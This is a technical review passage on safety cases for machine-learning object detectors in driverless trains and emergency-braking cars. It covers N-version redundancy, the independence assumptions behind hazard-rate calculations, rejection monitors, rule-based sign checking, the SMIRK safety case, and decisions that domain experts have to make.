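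Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared networks that process the same camera image. They used 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA and counted misses, false alarms and wrong classes together as errors. For each pair of networks, they reported the share of results that both got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. Adding these two shares gives the sum of the individual error rates, and the product of those rates can be no larger than the square of half that sum. This gives the highest overlap that independence would allow:

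| Pair of networks | Both wrong | Highest value if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Nagao and Machida conclude that networks with different designs share fewer errors. That is true of many pairs, but SSD and YOLOv5n, which come from different families, had the largest overlap in errors of the 21 pairs. Engineers therefore have to measure the overlap rather than infer it from the designs.

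Running five networks on one image produced fewer shared errors than running one network on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. YOLOv8n alone was wrong in 19.4% of cases. All five networks were wrong in 4.4% of cases, and YOLOv8n was wrong on all five camera views in 9.7%. Voting cannot correct an error made by all the networks or on all the views, so 4.4% and 9.7% are the lowest error rates any voting rule could achieve with these two setups.

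Actual voting results were well above those lower bounds. The best single network had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.588. Combining four networks and keeping each detection made by at least half of them raised mAP to 0.609. Adding SSD, the weakest network, as a fifth lowered it to 0.559.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) make the most detailed attempt to reach a railway safety target by combining channels. They consider unstaffed freight trains running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open lines. The dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. They set its tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

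The design uses cameras only and has two layers:

1. Each module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does.
2. Three such modules feed a second voter, which stops the train unless all three agree.

The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, apart from rare faults in the voters. The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016. It also assumes that the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day:

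One module: 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

Three modules: 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The result for three modules is almost 300 times better than the target. For a single module, the original paper states 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its inputs. The follow-up report *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023, published online in January 2024) corrects this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The result for three modules does not change.

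#### What the calculation assumes about independence

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that bad weather can affect both cameras in a module at once. They expect at least one channel to detect the condition and trigger an emergency stop. Their example is fog, which produces a series of identical images without clear shapes. Light fog that hides a distant obstacle but leaves the nearby track visible would not produce such images.

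One proposed way to show that the two image-processing programs fail independently is to identify the pixels that mattered most to each program's result. A chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical dependence, then compares the two sets of pixels over many images. If the test detects dependence, engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

The calculation requires the probability that both programs miss the same object, and passing this test does not establish it. One program may rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its surface, yet both may miss a dark object in shadow. A test that finds no dependence also does not prove that there is none, because a rare shared cause may not occur in the sample.

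By the formula for the floor, with two occasions a day and a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, such causes can make all six channels fail together on at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of occasions, or about one in 830,000. If all six missed the same one obstacle in 1,000, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 830 times the target.

At a miss rate of 4% per channel, at most about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses is allowed to be shared by the other five. In the simulation by Nagao and Machida, more than a fifth of YOLOv8n's errors were shared by four other networks. Obstacles on a track differ from cars in a simulated town, and the freight train's channels differ more from one another than five neural networks do. Still, the simulation makes a shared fraction of one in 33,000 very hard to believe without direct measurement. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million occasions without a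 joint failure, which a fleet of a thousand trains would need 3.4 years to accumulate.

The design would also raise false alarms, which the hazard rate does not include. If each channel raised a false alarm in one image out of 10,000 and processed ten images a second, about 22 images an hour would trigger an emergency stop. To avoid these stops, the voter would have to wait for several images to agree, which would lengthen the stopping distance.

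Both studies conclude that such a system is certifiable today for slow freight trains. But they note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so the argument depends on ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Peleska and colleagues consider a trustworthy safety argument currently infeasible for unstaffed high-speed passenger trains.

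### Rejecting outputs when networks disagree

When channels disagree, the system can withhold its output and switch to a fallback, such as slowing down. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests this idea on finding the track the train is on, a task that obstacle detection depends on. Three networks with different designs classify every pixel of a camera image as "track" or "background". The test set contains 2,328 images from the Nordland line in Norway.

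The study compares two ways of combining the networks. The first uses the output of the network with the highest confidence. This output was the best of the three for 56.9% of the images and the worst for just over 10%. In one tunnel image, the method selected a network that had found no track but had a confidence of 1.0. Each network produced 5 to 10 such failures in the test set.

The second method labels each pixel by a majority vote of the three networks. Its result matched the true track better than the best single network's for 32% of the images, and better than the second-best network's for almost 85%. Only 13 results were worse than the worst network's, each by at most 0.01 in intersection over union (IoU). In one example, all three networks wrongly marked track on the left, but in different places, so the vote removed it.

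To decide whether to trust a result, the system multiplies its confidence by the average overlap between the networks:

output confidence = combined confidence × (IoU₁₂ + IoU₁₃ + IoU₂₃) / 3

If two networks mark exactly the same track and the third marks none, the pairwise overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, so the output confidence is at most 0.33. That is below the study's limit of 0.56, so the train would slow down or stop. If all three networks marked the neighbouring track, the overlaps would all be 1 and the system would accept the wrong result.

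A safety argument has to exclude that second case, and the experiment offers little evidence about it. All three networks learned from the same images and received the same camera picture, and the test images were mostly simple. The limit of 0.56 is where the curves for average quality and the share of accepted images cross, and this point is unrelated to a tolerable failure rate. Raising the limit improved the average quality only slightly.

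#### What rejection can achieve

The benefit of rejecting outputs depends on the share of failures that the system recognises and on the safety of the fallback:

P(danger) = P(failure) × P(not rejected, given failure) + P(rejected) × P(fallback fails)

Suppose a detection system fails in 1% of encounters, and a monitor rejects 90% of these failures and 5% of the correct results. Undetected failures then occur in 0.1% of encounters. The monitor's rejections trigger the fallback in 5.85% of encounters, and if the fallback fails once in a hundred uses, it causes failures in another 0.06% of encounters. The total failure rate is 0.16%, about a sixth of the original. To reduce undetected failures to one in a million encounters, the monitor would have to reject 99.99% of the detection system's failures.

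Misses are particularly hard to recognise. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no low-scoring detection to reject, so the monitor must assess the whole image or compare it with another source. Disagreement between networks can help reveal a miss, but only if at least one of them has found the pedestrian.

### Checking signs against fixed rules

Developers can verify a small, simple checking program instead of a large network. Roßbach and Leuschel built such a checker for three signs used in shunting yards, as part of the German research project KI-LOK (*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, 2023). Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. All three signs show two semicircles, and only the angle differs.

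A YOLOv8 detector finds a sign and passes the image, the box and the class to the checker. The checker then takes these steps:

1. Cut out the box, resize it and convert it to grey.
2. Find the outlines of the shapes in it.
3. Look for two shapes that do not overlap and have similar areas and angles.
4. Accept the sign if the angle is within 18° of the expected value, which is 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7.

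The accepted ranges do not overlap. The checker could confirm a stop sign as Sh1 only if it mismeasured the angle by at least 27° or found two other suitable shapes inside the box. One check takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of YOLOv8 on 28,283 generated images with 43,638 signs:

| Detector | False alarms without and with the check | Correct detections without and with the check | Signs found without and with the check |
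|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 58% → 50% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 61% → 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 52% → 47% |

The check removed almost every false alarm, including detections with the wrong class, but it also removed 10% to 15% of the correct detections. The detectors had already missed 39% to 48% of the signs, and the check cannot recover those.

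These numbers do not support a claim about real signs. The researchers made the test images by pasting a few pictures of signs onto views from train cabs, then adding noise and blur and varying the brightness. The 20,460 accepted detections without a false alarm therefore represent far fewer independent samples. Dirt or a branch across a semicircle could change its outline in ways the test did not include. The checker is also a prototype that the researchers have not yet formally verified, and it uses the same camera image as the detector.

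The train's response to a rejected detection matters as much as the rejection rate. If an Sh1 ("track free") detection fails the check, the safe response is to withhold permission to pass. If an Sh0 (stop) detection fails, the train should still stop, because discarding the detection could let it run past a real stop sign. Used this way, the check guards against a false "track free" without adding missed stop signs.

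Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other measures in the project, such as systematic testing, for signs that the detector never reports. A map of the yard could add a further check during operation. If the map shows a sign ahead and the system has not confirmed one in time, the train can stop. This check would also work for the faded sign in the 12-image vote, because a map does not depend on the sign's paint, but it would not cover a temporary sign that nobody had entered on the map.

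## What domain experts decide and how guarantees enter a safety case

Every guarantee depends on choices such as which objects matter and what counts as missing one. The mathematics holds whether those choices are good or poor, so people who know the railway, the road or the runway approach need to make them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical example of such choices. It presents a complete safety case, with code and data, for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator.

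### Choices that statistics cannot make

#### Which objects matter, and from how far away

On a line with several tracks, the camera also sees signals meant for other trains. Andéol and colleagues labelled every visible signal in their larger railway study. If an image shows ten signals, missing only the train's own signal gives a loss of 10%, so a detector could miss it in every such image and still meet a 10% limit. A signalling engineer can say which signals apply to which track. The track also matters for obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues note that a train, unlike a car, must determine whether an obstacle is on its own track.

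Which objects a detector must detect also depends on the rest of the system. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a programme to digitalise German railways, describes a project on driverless shunting without passengers at up to 40 km/h. Its object detection can ignore collisions between trains because the project assumes that the train control system fully supervises every movement. On a track without that supervision, a guarantee for the same detector would not cover collisions with other trains.

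The distance range over which misses are counted can change the miss rate more than a better detector would. SMIRK missed children in 0.6% of the images within 80 metres and in 24% of those beyond. The 80-metre limit makes sense at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, because SMIRK has to act in the four seconds before a collision, and the car covers 78 metres in that time. At 100 km/h the car would cover 111 metres, and the 0.6% would exclude the distances beyond 80 metres, where the detector misses more children. Vehicle engineers can calculate the required detection distance from speed and braking performance. For trains, they also need a signalling engineer to specify where each signal must be readable.

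#### How much of an object a box must cover

In their first railway study, Andéol and colleagues suggested that covering a big part of a signal seems as useful in practice as covering all of it. The developers of the program that reads the signal's colour have to decide with a signalling engineer whether partial coverage is enough, because the uncovered part may contain the lit lamp. For a runway, the engineers who design the landing system decide.

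An arbitrary rule can also make the result unstable. The rule that boxes must cover 75% of an image's signals came from earlier work, and Andéol and colleagues describe the figure as arbitrary. They found that a slightly lower risk level can require a margin wide enough to cover one more signal. If the nearest box is far from that signal, every box in every image grows enormously.

#### A miss or a needless stop

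The SMIRK team held a workshop to assess two hazards. Missing a pedestrian may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. SMIRK's limits are much stricter for false alarms. The detector is allowed to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of images, but to raise only one false alarm within 80 metres per 1,000 images.

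This judgement depends on the driver. In a driverless car, a bound of 7% on misses would still be valid, but the reason for accepting it would no longer apply. For railways, Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal alongside detecting people and dangerous objects. The operator and its safety engineers therefore have to weigh missed detections against unnecessary braking. Drivers can say which errors they could correct in time, and an independent assessor should check the reasoning.

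#### The conditions in the operational design domain

Andéol and colleagues expect a usable signal detector to work whenever a human driver can spot the signal, including at night, in rain and when leaves hide part of it. They call the conditions in their first dataset far from exhaustive. Drivers and operators know which conditions occur on a line, and the safety assessor must agree that the list of conditions is complete enough.

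SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A guarantee for these conditions does not apply when two people cross together. Broadening the ODD without new data would be worse, because the guarantee would then appear to cover untested conditions.

Thomas and Conrad describe a proposal to divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", each with its own requirement and tests. This would make gaps easier to find, but somebody who knows the line still has to name the conditions.

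#### What counts as a correct label

SMIRK's rules require each labelled box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. The simulator draws these boxes automatically, but they can still distort the evaluation. In one image, a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm probably made the labelled box much taller. The predicted box had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.3 with the labelled box, so the evaluation counted a detected pedestrian as a false alarm.

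People draw the boxes that label objects in real images. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* treats inaccurate labels as one of the most critical concerns for a driverless train's track detector. Andéol and colleagues labelled their railway images by hand but do not report who did the labelling or whether signalling staff checked it.

Suppose a driver could read 1,000 signals in a set of images, but the annotators overlook 100 distant ones. If the detector misses those 100 and nine others, its measured miss rate is 1% (9 of 900), while the true rate is 10.9% (109 of 1,000). A signalling engineer with a plan of the line could find the missing labels.

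#### Which recordings are independent

Most of the 41 videos in the larger railway study show different lines, but Andéol and colleagues mention that a few share sections, especially near large stations in Paris. Two videos can therefore show the same signal, in which case they are not independent. Someone who knows the network can identify the shared sections, and a statistician can then decide what to count as one unit.

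How they selected the images may matter even more. They ran a pretrained detector over the videos with a low confidence threshold and kept the images in which it detected something. Signals that this detector missed were therefore less likely to enter the dataset, so miss rates measured on the dataset may be too low. Choosing images from a map of the signals would avoid this problem.

### Fixing the risk level and the loss in advance

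The proofs behind these bounds assume that the risk level α and the loss are fixed while the calibration data vary at random. If a team looks at the data and then chooses the loss that gives the smallest margin, the loss is no longer fixed because it depends on those data.

Suppose a team tries ten definitions of a miss, each with a bound that fails for 5% of calibration sets. If these failures were independent, at least one of the ten bounds would fail for 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of calibration sets. The team would also be likely to pick a failing bound, because it makes the detector look better than it is. A similar problem arises if the team changes α from 10% to 12% after seeing that 10% requires a very wide margin.

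A safety requirement should reflect how much risk is acceptable, but a risk level chosen after calibration tends to reflect what the detector can achieve. To avoid this, the team can record α, the loss, the matching rule and the relevant objects before anyone opens the calibration data, and an assessor can check the record.

Exploring detectors and settings is harmless if it uses data separate from the calibration and test data. In the first railway study, Andéol and colleagues compared several detectors on 300 images and then used 700 others for calibration. The SMIRK team likewise used development data to set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448, then tested the detector on pedestrians not used in development.

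### What collaborations have changed

The railway-signal studies include researchers from SNCF, the French national railway company. SNCF's high-speed lines can show signals inside the cab, but extending this to the whole network would cost too much, so a system that recognises signals could help drivers on secondary lines. The new dataset covers more lines than the earlier FRSign collection and allows several signals per image.

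The studies do not report that drivers or signalling engineers chose the loss, the 10% risk level or the matching rule. FRSign's creators coordinated their recordings with the national railway operator, while the new images came from internet videos. Andéol and colleagues conclude that certified detection will require collaboration with domain experts.

In the runway work by Airbus and ONERA, Cohen and colleagues define stability in terms of image changes that experts consider plausible. They do not explain how experts chose the tested ranges, and the required distance and IoU are still undecided.

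The German project safe.trAIn involved specialists much more. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß of Siemens Mobility, describes a consortium of manufacturers, researchers, standards bodies and assessors. The team used the railway's existing protection goals to derive two tasks, detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the train and its passengers. It began with detecting people in ideal conditions because most of the available data and knowledge came from the car industry.

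Defining the ODD took longer than planned. The safe.trAIn project ran for 39 months instead of 36, partly because of work on a German specification for railway ODDs and partly because test data were late. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* page describes the ODD as pivotal to the train's safety justification and architecture because it records the weather, the operating conditions, and the people and systems the train encounters.

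These collaborations changed the tasks, the data and the requirements, but none of the published results shows that they made a detector safer. Showing that would require a comparison, for example of the dangerous misses by detectors developed with and without advice from drivers. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a train prepared itself, ran its own tests and travelled without a driver on an open network. This demonstration shows that the technology works, but it doesn't measure how often it would fail.

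### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and asks for 34 documents, datasets and other items. The argument for SMIRK runs from hazard to evidence:

1. Hazards: SMIRK misses a pedestrian, or it brakes for something else.
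2. System requirement: SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. Component requirements: when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the component must recognise a pedestrian and reject objects unlike those in the training data.
4. Performance limits: for example, the component must find pedestrians in at least 93% of images within 80 metres.
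5. Data requirements: the images must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, they must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.
6. Tests: separate engineers test the finished component on data that its developers did not use.

The 93% in the fourth step comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach it, but they did not derive it from the severity of the hazard. If they had calibrated a statistical bound to this limit, the bound would not have reflected the hazard's severity either.

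Reviewers from the project's partners, all active in automotive research and development, inspected the requirements and added two. The component must find pedestrians of any size and of any appearance, and both requirements turned out to matter in the tests.

#### Data and test results

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures. The team ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the speed, direction and distance, and divided the figures between the datasets. The final test data contain 208,884 images but only three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

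SMIRK's component consists of a YOLOv5 detector and an anomaly filter, a second network that rejects detections unlike the training data. The table shows the results on the final test data.

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
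| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Series of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false alarms. The filter solved this but made misses within 50 metres about 18 times as frequent. More than 90% of the additional misses were of the construction worker, who was missed in 2,600 images, up from 54. The training data contained only people in casual or business clothes, so the filter probably treated work clothes as an anomaly.

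Within 80 metres, the complete component missed the construction worker in almost 2,600 images and the child in 294, although Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group. An average over all pedestrians does not show this difference, which matters because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a road.

The filter's rule for repeated images increases the danger. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether, even if the detector finds the person in every later image.

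Another problem is that the test in the last row of the table was looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-image series contain at most one miss, so only 1% may contain more, but the test allowed 3%. The result of 2.3% therefore passes the test but fails the requirement.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but two still ended in a collision. In one, a person started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hardly slowed down. Both cases meet the requirement, which covers braking but not stopping in time.

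#### The remaining assumptions

The safety case assumes that the hazard workshop produced the right requirements and that the test platform represents the one on which SMIRK will run. The second assumption is easy to defend in the simulator, but it would be the hardest part of the argument for a real car. All pedestrians in the simulator have the same radar signature, and nothing appears beside the road unless someone programs it. The tests for needless braking therefore used only simple shapes such as cubes and cones.

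Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, add that the argument is huge even for this very restricted ODD, and that it is unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

### Where a bound or a proof would fit

In a safety case, a guarantee is evidence for a particular claim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how engineers derive a component's requirements from its role in the system's hazards. A guarantee can show that a component meets such a requirement, but not that the requirement is the right one. For SMIRK, the division would look like this:

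| Claim in the safety case | What a guarantee could add | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | A bound on the average miss rate | That 7% is acceptable |
| It locates pedestrians to within 50 cm | A coverage guarantee for the position | Anything about pedestrians it misses |
| It works in all conditions within the ODD | A robustness proof for small changes in brightness | That it recognises other clothes or poses |
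| The test data are sufficient | The number of independent cases needed | That the cases resemble real traffic |
| The requirements follow from the hazards | Nothing | That the workshop found all the hazards |

The first row needs care because a bound for the detector alone would have supported a miss rate well below 1%, while the component that decides whether to brake had a miss rate of 3.2%. Engineers therefore need to calibrate on that component's final output, after every filter, and preferably count whole encounters.

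Domain experts must also choose what counts as one sample. The 3 × 616 = 1,848 scenarios in the final test data come from a fixed grid of speeds, angles and distances, not a random sample of encounters, so their number alone does not justify a 7% limit. If the claim concerns people who look different from the three figures, the data contain only three samples, one per figure. Conformal risk control could then support no risk level below 1/(3 + 1) = 25%, even with no misses.

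A robustness proof would belong with the claims about the ODD. Borg and colleagues chose testing instead because they considered formal methods less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5. A proof for the detector would not have revealed the problem with the construction worker, because the detector detected him reliably and the filter discarded the detections.

### Safety cases from 2025 and 2026

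The most relevant recent example is safe.trAIn's safety case for a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer explain that the team listed known weaknesses of AI, turned each into requirements specific to the train, and collected evidence that the design met them. Many of these requirements need a numerical threshold, but it is often unclear how a weakness affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer therefore recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set the thresholds together.

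The team could not show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones, or that the detector is reliable in rare and difficult situations. The project also did not address uncertainty in the detector's outputs. Statistical bounds could provide some of the missing evidence about uncertainty, but they would not settle the other two questions, because both concern situations that the calibration data may not represent.

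*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) includes uncertainty in a safety argument for an automated parking system's object detector. It uses evidence about the network and its operating conditions to calculate confidence values for the argument. Thomas and Conrad recommend a similar approach for trains and advise engineers to write the safety case during development, while its gaps can still influence the design. For instance, if SMIRK's developers had planned a separate claim for each kind of clothing, they might have added road workers to the training data.

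*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends safety cases to vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into driving actions. Such a model doesn't have to produce a list of detections. If it doesn't, engineers would have to attach a bound to its driving decisions, and domain experts would have to define what counts as a wrong decision.
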